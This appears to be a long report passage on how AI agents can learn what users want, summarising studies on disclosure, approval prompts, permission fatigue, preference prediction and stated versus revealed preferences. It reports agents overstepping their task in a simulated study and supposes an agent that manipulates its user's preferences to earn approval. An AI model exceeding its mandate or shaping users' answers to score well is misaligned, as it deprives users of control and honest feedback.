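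Some participants imagined sending the messages, while others imagined receiving them or being the person described. Overall, they were about as willing to accept messages from an AI agent as from a person, but which messages they accepted depended on who wrote them. When people imagined sharing information about themselves in a message they wrote, including their name made no significant difference to acceptance. But for the two less detailed kinds of message that named them, acceptance was about 24 percentage points lower when an agent wrote the message than when they wrote it themselves.

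Recipients were also 28 to 30 points less likely to accept a message in which an agent named the sender, and 13 to 15 points less likely when it named somebody else. But when a message was about somebody else and didn't identify them, recipients accepted more detail from an agent than from a person, by about 15 points. If an agent simply shared a little less than its user would, it could therefore leave out details that nobody minded and still include the name.

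People's general attitudes predicted only some of their preferences. Their attitudes to AI did not significantly predict how willing they were to accept messages, or how much they minded an agent sending them. Nor did their need for privacy predict their overall willingness, but it did predict how they felt about naming people. In situations that involved other people's information, participants with a fairly low need for privacy (one standard deviation below the average) accepted about 25% of the messages that fully identified someone, while those with a fairly high need (one standard deviation above) accepted about 15%. Both groups accepted around 72% of anonymous messages. A broad question about privacy might therefore help an agent decide whether to name someone, but not how much else to say.

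A record of past disclosures would not have reliably predicted people's answers either. Guo and colleagues found that one person's answers in two different situations matched for 64% of the messages. Answers from two different people in the same situation matched 59% of the time, and coin tosses would match 50% of the time.

Different people judged the human and AI versions, so the study can't show whether any one person would send a message herself but forbid her agent to send it. The disclosures were also imaginary and chosen to break privacy norms, so people may feel quite differently about real, routine ones, such as an agent giving a traveller's name to an airline.

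Some acts may lose their point when an agent does them. In *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 70 people about 12 everyday tasks and 20 kinds of relationship. Participants were less willing to let AI act for them with people they were close to than in social and professional settings. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to concerns about privacy and trust. But a mother may also value a birthday message because her daughter took the time to write it. In that case, an agent could write exactly what the daughter would have written and still not produce the message either of them wanted.

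### One rule for everyone's car and another for one's own

People can also want other people's agents to behave differently from their own. For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed Americans online in 2015 about self-driving cars that must either kill pedestrians or sacrifice their passengers. Of 182 participants in the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

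In another survey, 259 people imagined riding in the car, some of them with a relative. They tended to consider the sacrifice moral even with a relative on board. But when they imagined that the car would sacrifice them and their relative, their median likelihood of buying it was 19 on a 100-point scale, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. Another 267 people divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. They gave a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality, 50 when considering other people's cars and 33 when considering their own.

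These answers need not be hypocritical. Suppose that in a city of a million people who all own such cars, 100 cars a year have to choose between one passenger and ten pedestrians. If every car protects its passenger, 1,000 pedestrians die, or one resident in 1,000. If every car sacrifices its passenger, 100 people die, or one in 10,000, so everyone is safer. But an owner who secretly sets her own car to protect her escapes even that smaller risk, and the danger she adds falls almost entirely on other people. She can therefore sincerely want every other car to sacrifice its passenger while wanting her own to protect her.

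Someone's answers to a survey about how AI agents should behave could therefore predict how she would vote but not what she wants from her own agent. The same conflict could arise when someone sells a used car. She might support a law requiring every agent to disclose faults, because she also buys cars, but want her own agent to keep quiet about a faulty gearbox until the law passed.

Participants also disliked the idea of solving this with a law. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a law requiring it to minimise deaths and 21 with one. They considered it equally moral for a human driver and a computer to make the sacrifice, but were more willing to see the law require it of the computer. Average support was below the midpoint of the scale even for computers.

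Nobody in these surveys bought a car, and hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving one. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that such early opinions may not last. Most owners will also never face this choice, so buyers might quickly forget about it once they have seen the price and the safety record.

### Relatives who decide for patients

Medicine has much longer experience with people who act for others. When patients are too ill to speak for themselves, doctors often ask a relative what treatment the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and a relative or other representative tried to guess their answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the representatives were right 68% of the time.

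They did no better when the patient had chosen them for the role or had discussed her wishes with them beforehand. The 68% may overstate how much they knew about the individual patient, since guessing what most patients want could have been right about as often. Relatives who have known someone for decades can evidently predict her wishes poorly, and a conversation may not help them much.

Many patients may nevertheless want a relative to decide, because they care about who makes the decision as well as whether it matches what they said. An *advance directive* is a statement of what treatment someone wants if she can no longer decide. In *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?*, Sehgal, Galbraith and colleagues (1992) asked 150 dialysis patients whether they would want to stay on dialysis if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease. The researchers then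 asked how much leeway a doctor and a representative should have to override that answer if doing so was in the patient's best interests.

The patients disagreed widely about how much leeway to allow: 39% would allow none, 19% a little, 11% a lot and 31% complete leeway. Two patients could give the same answer about dialysis, one meaning it as an order and the other as a suggestion. Someone who predicted that answer perfectly would still not know how each patient meant it.

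An AI agent could ask its user a similar question. If the traveller tells it to buy the cheapest flight, she could also say whether it may spend $30 more to avoid a 14-hour layover, or ignore the price if it finds a much better flight. She might give it plenty of leeway with flights but none with her medical records. The dialysis patients, though, were giving leeway to a doctor and someone close to them, and a person who would trust her sister to overrule her may not trust a program to do it.

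## When do people want the agent to ask first?

An agent can ask how much leeway it has instead of guessing. A question at the right moment avoids many of the problems with surveys, past bookings and written instructions, because the traveller is answering about a specific flight and can see the real fare. But each question takes her time, and if the agent asked about everything, she might as well book the flight herself.

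Users may want an agent to ask first even when it could predict their decision, because they want to make the decision themselves. This preference seems to be common. Half of the Australians in Conjointly's survey wouldn't let an agent do any of ten everyday tasks without checking first, and many of Wheeler and colleagues' participants wanted an AI to carry out a task but leave the final approval to them.

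### What people say about approval

The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* describes a survey of more than a thousand people in several parts of the world. For high-stakes tasks, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions or organising family logistics, about eight in ten preferred an AI system that asks before it acts, even if that makes it slower.

A YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, run with the payments company Visa, gives some idea of how high the stakes have to be. Of the 42% who were likely to let AI buy things for them, two-thirds would use a safeguard that let a person review purchases above a certain amount. They disagreed about the amount. 48% would not let an agent spend more than $25 without authorisation, and 81% would not let it spend more than $100. A standard limit of $100 would be too high for about half of these people, while a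 limit of $25 would bother the other half with unwanted questions. An agent could avoid both problems by asking each user for their own limit, since one answer would cover many later purchases.

Nobody in either survey had to answer the prompts they asked for or wait for the agent, so a slower agent was easy to accept.

### What people do when an agent asks

The best records of real approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's logs show that new users let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Instead of approving each step, they seem to watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That works for code that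 a programmer can restore, but it would work poorly for a purchase that can't be undone, such as a non-refundable ticket.

The logs don't prove that experience made people more trusting, because those who disliked working this way may have left long before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, also points out that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences.

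Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, but many users also seem to approve them without reading. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Still, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for the work, so they don't approve everything it proposes.

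Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that how closely people examined an agent's requests depended on time pressure, trust and the importance of the task. They advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference. Refusals can be unclear too. If the traveller rejects a $900 fare, she may want a cheaper flight or may have decided not to fly.

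Some users turn on automatic approval instead of answering prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of 290 reports of trouble with agents' handling of files. These users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the reports, including some of those 80, the prompt was too unclear to judge, often because it showed a command without explaining what the command would do to the user's files.

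People who don't write software behave in much the same way. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved or blocked each action themselves, and others left this to an automatic reviewer. The rest set four rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

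The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, or 81%, which is close to the share who preferred to be asked in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey. But when the agent asked, they often said yes. The agent went beyond its task 245 times with these participants. It completed the action in 148 of those cases, including 133 where the participant had just approved it. People who judged every action blocked about 20 percentage points more of this overreach, but the groups differed in several ways, so the experiment can't show why. Some participants may also have been pleased with extras they hadn't requested, though Yan would count those as failures.

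### The kind of help people prefer

People who want to make a decision themselves may do worse as a result. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and nobody knew what the chips were worth to the others. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. An Advisor suggested a move the player could accept or change. A Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. Players could also take any turn without the AI's help.

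Afterwards, participants said which kind of help they would choose if they played again. The last column compares each group's total gain with that of earlier groups that played without AI, which reached 53.7% of the maximum possible gain.

| Kind of help | Would choose it again | Change in group gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor | 44.0% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15.2% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19.3% | +8.4 |
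| None | 21.4% | n/a |

Only the Delegate's improvement was statistically significant (*p* = 0.033), but not after correcting for the testing of three kinds of help (*p* = 0.10). Zhu and colleagues think the Advisor and Coach helped the groups little because players weakened or ignored good proposals. Players changed 29% of the offers they requested from the Advisor, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it, and revised only 31% of their own offers after hearing from the Coach. Time pressure may also have contributed, since players had 60 seconds per turn and spent about ten of them waiting for the AI.

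Most people's choice of help wasn't necessarily a mistake. The Delegate's advantage was clearest for the group as a whole. In games where it was available, players who never used it to make an offer gained slightly more on average than those who did, perhaps because they were better traders or because they benefited from other players' delegates. Many who preferred the Advisor also said they liked staying in control. If they meant it, they may have been willing to give up a small part of a bonus that averaged $4.50. The experiment didn't measure how much they valued control, so we can't determine whether they chose badly.

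### Predicting the answer instead of asking

An agent could ask less often if it could predict people's answers. Wu and colleagues tried to predict them in a vignette study of an imaginary assistant. Each of their 205 participants (203 after exclusions) answered 20 permission questions in areas such as health, shopping and travel. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant requested data it didn't need. No real data were at stake. The researchers also asked about privacy at the start to make participants think about it, which may have made them more careful than usual.

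For data that the tasks required, participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time in 55% of cases. They chose "always share" in 34% and "never share" in 11%. They chose "always share" most often for entertainment (56%) and least often for finance (22%).

People who rated themselves as more concerned about privacy chose "never" more often. The pattern for "always" was less consistent, since people with medium concern chose it less often than those with high concern. Participants also said which areas worried them, and those answers were more informative. People who were worried about travel chose "always" for 20% of travel requests, compared with 36% for all participants, but they also chose "never" less often, at 4% compared with 10.5%. For the remaining 76% of requests, they wanted the assistant to check again, compared with 54% for all participants. Worry about shopping had a similar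 but smaller effect, and worry about finance made little difference. At least for travel, then, a user who says she is concerned about privacy may want the agent to consult her rather than refuse every request on her behalf.

The prediction model combined two methods. A language model read each person's past decisions, along with their demographics, experience with AI and privacy concerns. A second program looked for participants who had made similar decisions, much as a film service recommends what similar viewers liked. The model became more accurate as it saw more of a person's past answers:

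| Past tasks the model could see | Accuracy | Refusals it wrongly predicted as sharing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1–4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 2–8 | 82.1% | 21.2% |
| 3–12 | 83.7% | 18.7% |
| 4–16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

A handful of a person's past answers raised the model's accuracy by almost 11 percentage points, more than all the later answers combined. Without a history, the model was right 66.9% of the time, but we can't tell from this how much privacy concern contributed, because the model also knew other things about each person. Privacy concern also didn't differ significantly between the people the model predicted best and those it predicted worst. The consistency of people's answers seemed to matter more. One participant usually shared data about travel, health and the home but refused requests about finance, shopping and social life, and the model predicted that person's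 answers correctly only 49% of the time.

When Wu and colleagues kept only the predictions in which the model was most confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of requests. They may also be the requests that matter least. The model was right every time about fitness goals and hobbies, which nearly everyone shared, but only 59% of the time about payment details. Because the data excluded every "ask me next time" answer, the model never had to predict when someone would want to be asked.

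Asking people to describe their preferences helps less than watching a few of their decisions. In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) had 307 smartphone users write a short privacy statement and then decide whether various apps should get access to things like their photos or location. GPT-4o matched 66.5% of their decisions without the statement and 70.4% with it. A model from Mistral improved from 67.4% to 69.9%.

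Individual results varied widely around those averages. The statement improved accuracy by as much as 55 percentage points for one person and reduced it by 33 for another. It helped most when people held strong views and acted on them, like the participant who wrote that they grant every permission an app requests. It reduced accuracy when people's actions contradicted what they had written.

Groschupp and colleagues also showed participants some of the decisions on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, along with its reasons. Participants changed their minds and sided with the model 49% of the time. They accepted the model's refusal in 60% of the cases where they had allowed access, but accepted its decision to allow access in only 27% of the cases where they had refused. Some had probably overlooked something at first, while others may have given in to a persuasive explanation.

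An agent can also use its user's past decisions to settle new cases where they apply, and ask about the other cases. *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Fawaz et al., 2025) presents a system that does this. If someone let a bank have her full social security number to open an account, the system infers that the same bank may have part of the number for the same purpose, but not that a hotel may have it.

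They tested the system on older surveys about smart speakers and student records, using 60 past answers per person. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system decided 76% of the speaker requests and 56% of the student ones, and left the rest to the user. On the speaker requests it decided, it scored 87 out of 100 at identifying what people would approve, on a measure that penalises both sharing too much and sharing too little. On the same requests, the model alone scored 82 when it read the past answers and 49 when it relied on its general sense of what is appropriate. The model alone also did much worse on the requests the system had left to the user, which suggests the system was asking about the right ones. But people sometimes contradict themselves. One person refused to share bank details for making transactions, then approved sharing them with no stated purpose, which no logic could have predicted.

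### A rule for asking

Even a good prediction is sometimes wrong, so whether to ask depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose the agent has a probability *p* of choosing wrongly, a mistake costs the user *C*, and a question costs her *q* in time and annoyance. If she always answers correctly, a question prevents an expected loss of *pC*. The agent should therefore ask when

*pC* > *q*.

If a mistake counts as a loss of 10 and a question as a loss of 1, the agent should ask whenever its accuracy is below 90%. At 85.1% accuracy, the expected loss from acting without asking is 0.149 × 10 = 1.49, so the agent should ask. At 94.4%, the expected loss is 0.56, so it should act.

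An agent can also act on some requests and ask about the rest. With each question counted as one unit of burden on the user, an agent like the one Wu and colleagues built would impose 149 units over 100 requests if it always acted and 100 if it always asked. If it acted only on the 25.9 requests where it was most confident, its mistakes would add 14.5 units and its questions 74.1, for a total of about 89. This is the lowest of the three totals, but only 11% lower than asking every time.

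In these sums, every mistake is equally bad. When the model used all of a person's history, it was wrong about 7% of the time when it predicted "share" and about 28% of the time when it predicted "refuse". If both mistakes carry a loss of 10, the agent should share data without asking and check with the user before withholding any, which is the reverse of what most people would want for a passport number. If wrongly sharing data instead carries a loss of 50 and wrongly withholding it a loss of 2, the expected losses are 3.6 for sharing and 0.6 for withholding, so the agent should ask before sharing and may withhold data without asking.

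Groschupp and colleagues tested a policy of this kind. They accepted GPT-4o's decision to grant access only when it was completely confident, but accepted a refusal at 50% confidence. The model could then decide 64% of the requests without ever granting access that the user had refused. However, in 30% of those decisions it refused access that the user would have allowed.

The rule also leaves out the user's wish to make the decision herself. If being consulted is worth *v* to her whatever the outcome, the agent should ask when *pC* + *v* > *q*. With *v* at 0.5, the agent should ask even with the 94.4% prediction, because 0.56 + 0.5 is more than 1. If *v* is larger than *q*, it should ask even when it is certain of the answer. A user might want that for her medical records but place no value on being consulted about her shopping list, so one value of *v* per user isn't enough.

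An agent may be able to check with the user without needing a reply each time. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it could announce what it is about to do and go ahead unless she stops it within a set time. She may be asleep when the message arrives, so this would suit a restaurant booking better than a transfer of her savings.

### When people stop reading the questions

The rule assumes that the user answers correctly, and the evidence from Claude Code makes that doubtful. If she catches only a share *h* of the agent's mistakes, the agent should ask when

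*hpC* > *q*.

If *h* is roughly 13.6%, the share of testers who refused the dangerous command, then at 85.1% accuracy a question now prevents an expected loss of only 0.136 × 1.49 = 0.2, which is less than the loss from asking it. Asking would be worthwhile only if the loss from a mistake were at least about 49 times the loss from asking. That ratio is about 39 using the 17% who refused early in a session, and about 134 using the 5% who refused after 50 prompts. These estimates combine two very different tasks, and a traveller would probably notice a wrong destination more easily than a tester notices a bad command. But they show how quickly a question loses its value when people answer out of habit.

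Each question may also make the next answer worse. If the agent asks about every seat and meal, the traveller may approve the release of her passport number without reading the request. The agent should therefore skip some questions that would be worth asking on their own, so that she still pays attention to the ones about money, documents and actions it can't undo.

Fatigue also distorts the record that the agent learns from. A program that predicted "approve" for every Claude Code prompt would be right 97% of the time, partly because users have stopped reading the prompts. If a mistake counts as a loss of 10 and a question as a loss of 1, acting without asking has an expected loss of only 0.3, so under the simple rule the agent should never ask again.

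## Which signal counts when they conflict?

An agent that has stopped asking has to rely on what it already knows about its user, and that information may conflict. Suppose a woman tells her agent that she wants to eat healthily, but her delivery app shows that she ordered a burger or a pizza on 40 of the last 50 evenings. She now leaves the choice of dinner to the agent.

Her past orders are clearly the better predictor. An agent that guessed "burger or pizza" every night would have been right 80% of the time, compared with 20% for one that followed what she said she wanted. But this comparison assumes that the agent should order whatever she would have ordered. If she regretted 30 of those 40 meals the next morning, then on most evenings the more accurate agent would have bought her a dinner she regretted.

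### Why she says one thing and orders another

Her words and her orders could differ for at least five reasons, and each gives the agent grounds to distrust something different.

| Cause | What to trust less | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Orders she places when hungry | She picks healthier dinners when she orders in the morning |
| Misinformation | Orders based on the mistake | She switches once she sees what is in the dish |
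| Answering to look good | What she says | She turns down healthier dinners that cost no more and taste as good to her |
| Random error | Any single order or answer | The conflict disappears when she orders or answers again |
| A good reason that evening | Neither, though the order may not apply to other evenings | She orders pizza when she has guests, and stands by it later |

Random error could easily explain one odd order, but not her record. If she were equally likely to order healthy or unhealthy food each evening, the chance of 40 or more unhealthy dinners in 50 would be about one in 84,000.

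Temptation is harder to distinguish from a wish to look good, because both lead to healthy answers and unhealthy dinners. The agent could offer to take her dinner order in the morning and make it hard to change later. If her problem is temptation, she has a reason to accept and choose soup. If she only wanted to sound healthy, she has less reason to do so, because she would have to eat the soup.

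She may also have placed her 40 orders for different reasons. Perhaps she shared ten of the pizzas with friends, chose five dishes because she wrongly thought they were healthy, and ordered the rest because she was tired and hungry. An agent that blamed all 40 on weak willpower would order healthy food even when she wanted pizza to share with friends.

### When ordering more leaves her worse off

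Suppose a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of an online platform that aims to make its users happy but can observe only how much they consume.

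In one model of platform use, each user has two systems. System 1 acts on impulse, while system 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform. Whenever an item appeals to system 1, the user automatically goes on to the next one. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue.

The model describes feeds of posts or videos, but it also fits an agent that suggests small dishes one at a time to add to tonight's order. It has four quantities:

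- *v* is the average value of a dish to her while she still wants more food.
- *W* is what each dish costs her, including money and health. (In the original model, it is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.)
- *q* is the chance, after each dish, that she still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a dish is tempting enough to make her accept the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this *moreishness*.

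On average, the number of dishes she orders is

1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

and her net benefit is

(*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

In both formulas, the first part covers the dishes she wants and the second covers the extra dishes she accepts after she has had enough. These have no value to her, but she still bears their cost.

Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. As the dishes become more tempting, she orders more and benefits less:

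| Moreishness (*p*) | Dishes ordered | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

If the agent took each accepted dish as a sign that she was happy, it would keep making its suggestions more tempting until she ordered twice as much and gained nothing from it. If the dishes became any more tempting, she would expect the agent to leave her worse off and would delete the app. The company would see its figures rise steadily until she suddenly left. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises consumption always leaves the user with zero benefit.

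The agent couldn't discover the problem just by counting dishes. If *p* were 0 and *q* were 0.9, she would also order ten dishes on average, but her net benefit would be 10.

Tempting food isn't always bad for her in this model. If the dishes with a moreishness of 0.5 were also tastier, raising *v* to 2.4, her benefit would be 6 instead of 5. Maximising consumption also works fairly well when no option is very moreish and all are about equally valuable, so the host can safely keep refilling a bowl of salad.

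Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out which situation a platform is in. It could ask users how much time they want to spend there and compare that with how much they actually spend. It could check whether people visit less often even as their visits get longer. Or it could add a break, which should matter little to someone who wants to continue but give someone acting on impulse a chance to leave. An ordering agent could wait ten minutes before placing an order and see how often its user cancels. It would have to keep the wait short, since she might also cancel out of impatience.

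Kleinberg and colleagues' model assumes that system 2's preferences are the user's actual preferences. Because this is an assumption, their results can show what follows if she is making a mistake when she orders a burger at nine in the evening, but not whether she is making one.

### Feeds ranked by what people say they want

Social media companies mostly rank posts by predicting what users will do, such as share a post or linger on it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether Twitter users wanted the posts this method selected. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Americans and collected two sets of tweets for each person: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then said whether they wanted to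 see tweets like each one.

Twitter users rated the algorithm's selection only 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological feed. They rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets, and the algorithm's were also much angrier. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose their tweets. For political tweets at least, time spent was a poor measure of what people said they wanted.

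Milli and colleagues then simulated a third feed, made up of the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had judged. These tweets were happier than the algorithm's selection, and less angry, less partisan and less hostile.

That seems to favour following what people say, but the hostility participants removed was mostly aimed at their own side. The third feed had fewer attacks on the reader's side and fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, but attacks on those opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. The two feeds also did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about either side.

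A stated preference is therefore not always the considerate or open-minded one. Milli and colleagues contrast their result with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues. In that study, ranking by engagement favoured people of the user's own race or religion, and ranking by stated preferences reduced that bias. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their political side deliberately as well as on impulse. If so, giving them more time to think wouldn't remove the political bias.

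Nobody used the third feed, and Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from. The algorithm had picked about half of these, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to include. Milli and colleagues also asked a fairly specific question, similar to asking the woman whether she wants more dinners like last night's. An agent should learn more from that than from asking whether she wants to eat healthily.

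In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave Americans aged 18 to 24 one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but showed no such preference in their reactions.

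In interviews, 20 participants arranged a feed for an imaginary young person, choosing from 15 posts. Most tried to make it accurate and balanced. Their feeds had more reliable sources near the top than a feed ranked by the posts' original engagement, and participants were generally more satisfied with them. Unlike Milli and colleagues' third feed, these feeds had about as much political variety as the engagement-ranked feed.

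But it is easier to make healthy choices for someone else than for yourself. The participants may have selected what they thought a young person ought to read, and nobody had to use the resulting feed. Kim and colleagues also excluded four people whose coins and reactions didn't show the kind of conflict being studied, so the interviews can't show how people without that conflict would have built a feed.

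Two participants wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable. They ended up with feeds much like the one ranked by engagement. The woman could have the same problem if she wants healthy food and chooses a salad with more calories than the burger. Neither her past orders nor her stated aim would reveal the mistake, but an agent that could look up the ingredients might.

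Research on what people want from AI itself is at an earlier stage. In *AI and Agency*, Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) distinguish people's long-term aspirations from immediate desires that they often regret. A nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI mainly valued it for practical purposes, such as completing tasks, finding information and learning, and less often reported social and emotional benefits. If an assistant keeps someone chatting for an hour, that might therefore have little to do with why they wanted an assistant.

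In a second study, Iyer and colleagues found that people who felt more able to shape an AI's answers also reported gaining more capabilities from it. They conclude that designers should prioritize users' control. They may be right, but getting good results from AI might also make people feel more in control of it. The studies asked people about their aspirations but did not test whether an assistant that followed those aspirations would leave them better off.

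### The case for leaving her orders alone

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein have defended policies that nudge people towards healthier choices, for instance by putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. They say these policies make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, Sugden (2016) argues that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of this phrase. One covers many cases but no longer rules out paternalism, while the other makes it more meaningful to say that people want to make the healthier choice but covers fewer cases.

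The woman's statement is similarly ambiguous. "I want to eat healthily" might mean only that she would like to be healthier, as almost everyone would, or it might mean that she wants help to stop ordering pizza. Only the second meaning gives the agent much reason to interfere, and even then she may want a suggestion rather than a refusal.

She may also have picked up her ideal from others. Sugden points out that the public already knows the standard health advice, which in Britain includes eating at least five portions of fruit and vegetables a day. Someone asked about food might repeat this advice without having decided to live by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale similarly read the instructions that PRISM participants wrote for an AI model as "top of mind" preferences that recent media coverage may have influenced. An ideal she picked up from others can still become her own, and the agent has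 better evidence of this if she has turned down food she likes for the sake of her health.

She might also be sincere but unable to afford what she wants. Suppose a healthy dinner costs $22 and a pizza costs $12. Replacing all 40 unhealthy dinners over the 50 evenings would have cost her $400 more. Cooking might be cheaper, but she may have no time for it after a late shift. An agent that held her to her stated aim could spend money she needs for rent.

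Helping someone resist a temptation is also different from deciding for her what counts as one. Many people would let a developer stop an agent from gambling away a reckless user's savings, but ordering a pizza does much less harm. If the agent can override her dinner order because it contradicts something she once said, it could use the same reasoning to cancel her holiday because she values thrift.

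### When an agent may set a choice aside

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a rule for handling a person's inconsistent choices without deciding which of them reveals what she truly wants. Under this rule, one option is better for her than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. When her choices between two options conflict, the rule ranks neither above the other.

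Suppose that when the woman orders dinner in the morning, she prefers soup to salad and salad to a burger. In the evening, she prefers the burger to soup and soup to salad. Her rankings conflict over the burger, but she prefers soup to salad both times. The agent can therefore rule out salad whenever soup is on the menu. If it considered only her stated aim, it might order the salad because it is the healthiest dish.

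To get further, the agent would need a reason to ignore some of her choices. Bernheim and Rangel think it is reasonable to ignore a choice when the person misunderstood the options, such as when she overlooked something or wrongly predicted the consequences. They mention American visitors to Britain, who are sometimes hurt because they look only left before stepping into the road. They know that traffic comes from the right and don't want to be hit, so their behaviour doesn't reveal a preference for danger.

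By the same reasoning, the agent could ignore an order for a "harvest bowl" if the woman thought it had 500 calories when it had 1,200. It could check by asking her what she believed or showing her the correct figure. Bernheim and Rangel would accept such evidence, as well as evidence from psychology and neuroscience, but only to decide which of her choices to count, not to replace them altogether. They allow more paternalism when nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with young children or people with dementia.

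Temptation is a harder case for them, because someone who decides in the morning to skip a burger and then eats one that evening may know exactly what is in it. Some would trust her morning choice because she makes it at a distance from the food. Others would trust her evening choice because they think people can properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and think about it too abstractly beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel argue that her choices can't settle this. Asking her which choice to follow won't settle it either. If she answers in the morning, she is again deciding at a distance, and the two sides disagree about whether distance makes her choice more trustworthy.

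They therefore don't share Kleinberg and colleagues' starting assumption that a person's forward-looking side is the one that counts. They make an exception for addiction, citing evidence that cues associated with a drug disrupt the brain's ability to forecast rewards. In that case, they would rely on choices made away from those cues. The agent would need similar evidence about burgers to treat a burger advertisement the same way.

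The agent also can't simply follow the more common choice. The user may have ordered burgers or pizza on 40 of the 50 evenings because she is nearly always hungry when she orders. If the menu listed calories on only one evening, her choice that evening might be the best informed.

On this view, her statement that she wants to eat healthily is not a choice, but the agent can help her turn it into one. Each morning it could offer to order soup for that evening, then let her change the order after a short wait. She would still be free to have a burger, and the agent would learn from each change. If she wanted firmer help, she could ask it to refuse changes after noon. Her morning choices would then carry more weight because she had asked for that, not because the agent had decided they were her real preferences.

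### Asking her the next morning

The agent could also try to resolve the conflict by asking her afterwards whether she was glad she ate that dinner. By then she knows how it tasted, what it cost and how she slept. If she regrets the burgers she ate alone but not the pizzas she shared with friends, the agent would learn to treat the two differently. It couldn't learn that from the number of orders or from her general aim.

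However, her answer may depend on when the agent asks. Just after dinner, she might remember mainly how good the burger was. By the next morning the pleasure has gone, but she may still have indigestion. Asking her at breakfast therefore tends to favour the preferences she has when she orders at breakfast, so it isn't a neutral way to choose between her morning and evening preferences.

A more serious problem is that the agent can influence her answer. Suppose two similar women use different agents. One agent orders burgers and tells its user every night that she has earned a treat, while the other orders soup and praises its user's discipline. After three months, each woman says she is glad about nine out of ten dinners. Both agents get the same score, and each has helped produce the approval it is scored on.

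To address this kind of influence, Kanwal and Tran proposed limits on how far an agent may shift its user's preferences. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue more broadly in *Position* that it isn't enough for an AI system to be truthful and follow its user's intentions, because it can manipulate those intentions. They want developers to make preserving people's long-term agency a goal in its own right. A user might be perfectly satisfied with her agent even after losing the ability to order a meal without it.

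An agent can't avoid all influence on people's preferences. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that agents should help people construct their preferences as well as ask about them. Someone who has never thought much about food may need to compare a few meals before she can say what "healthy" means to her. But how the agent presents those meals could affect her answer.

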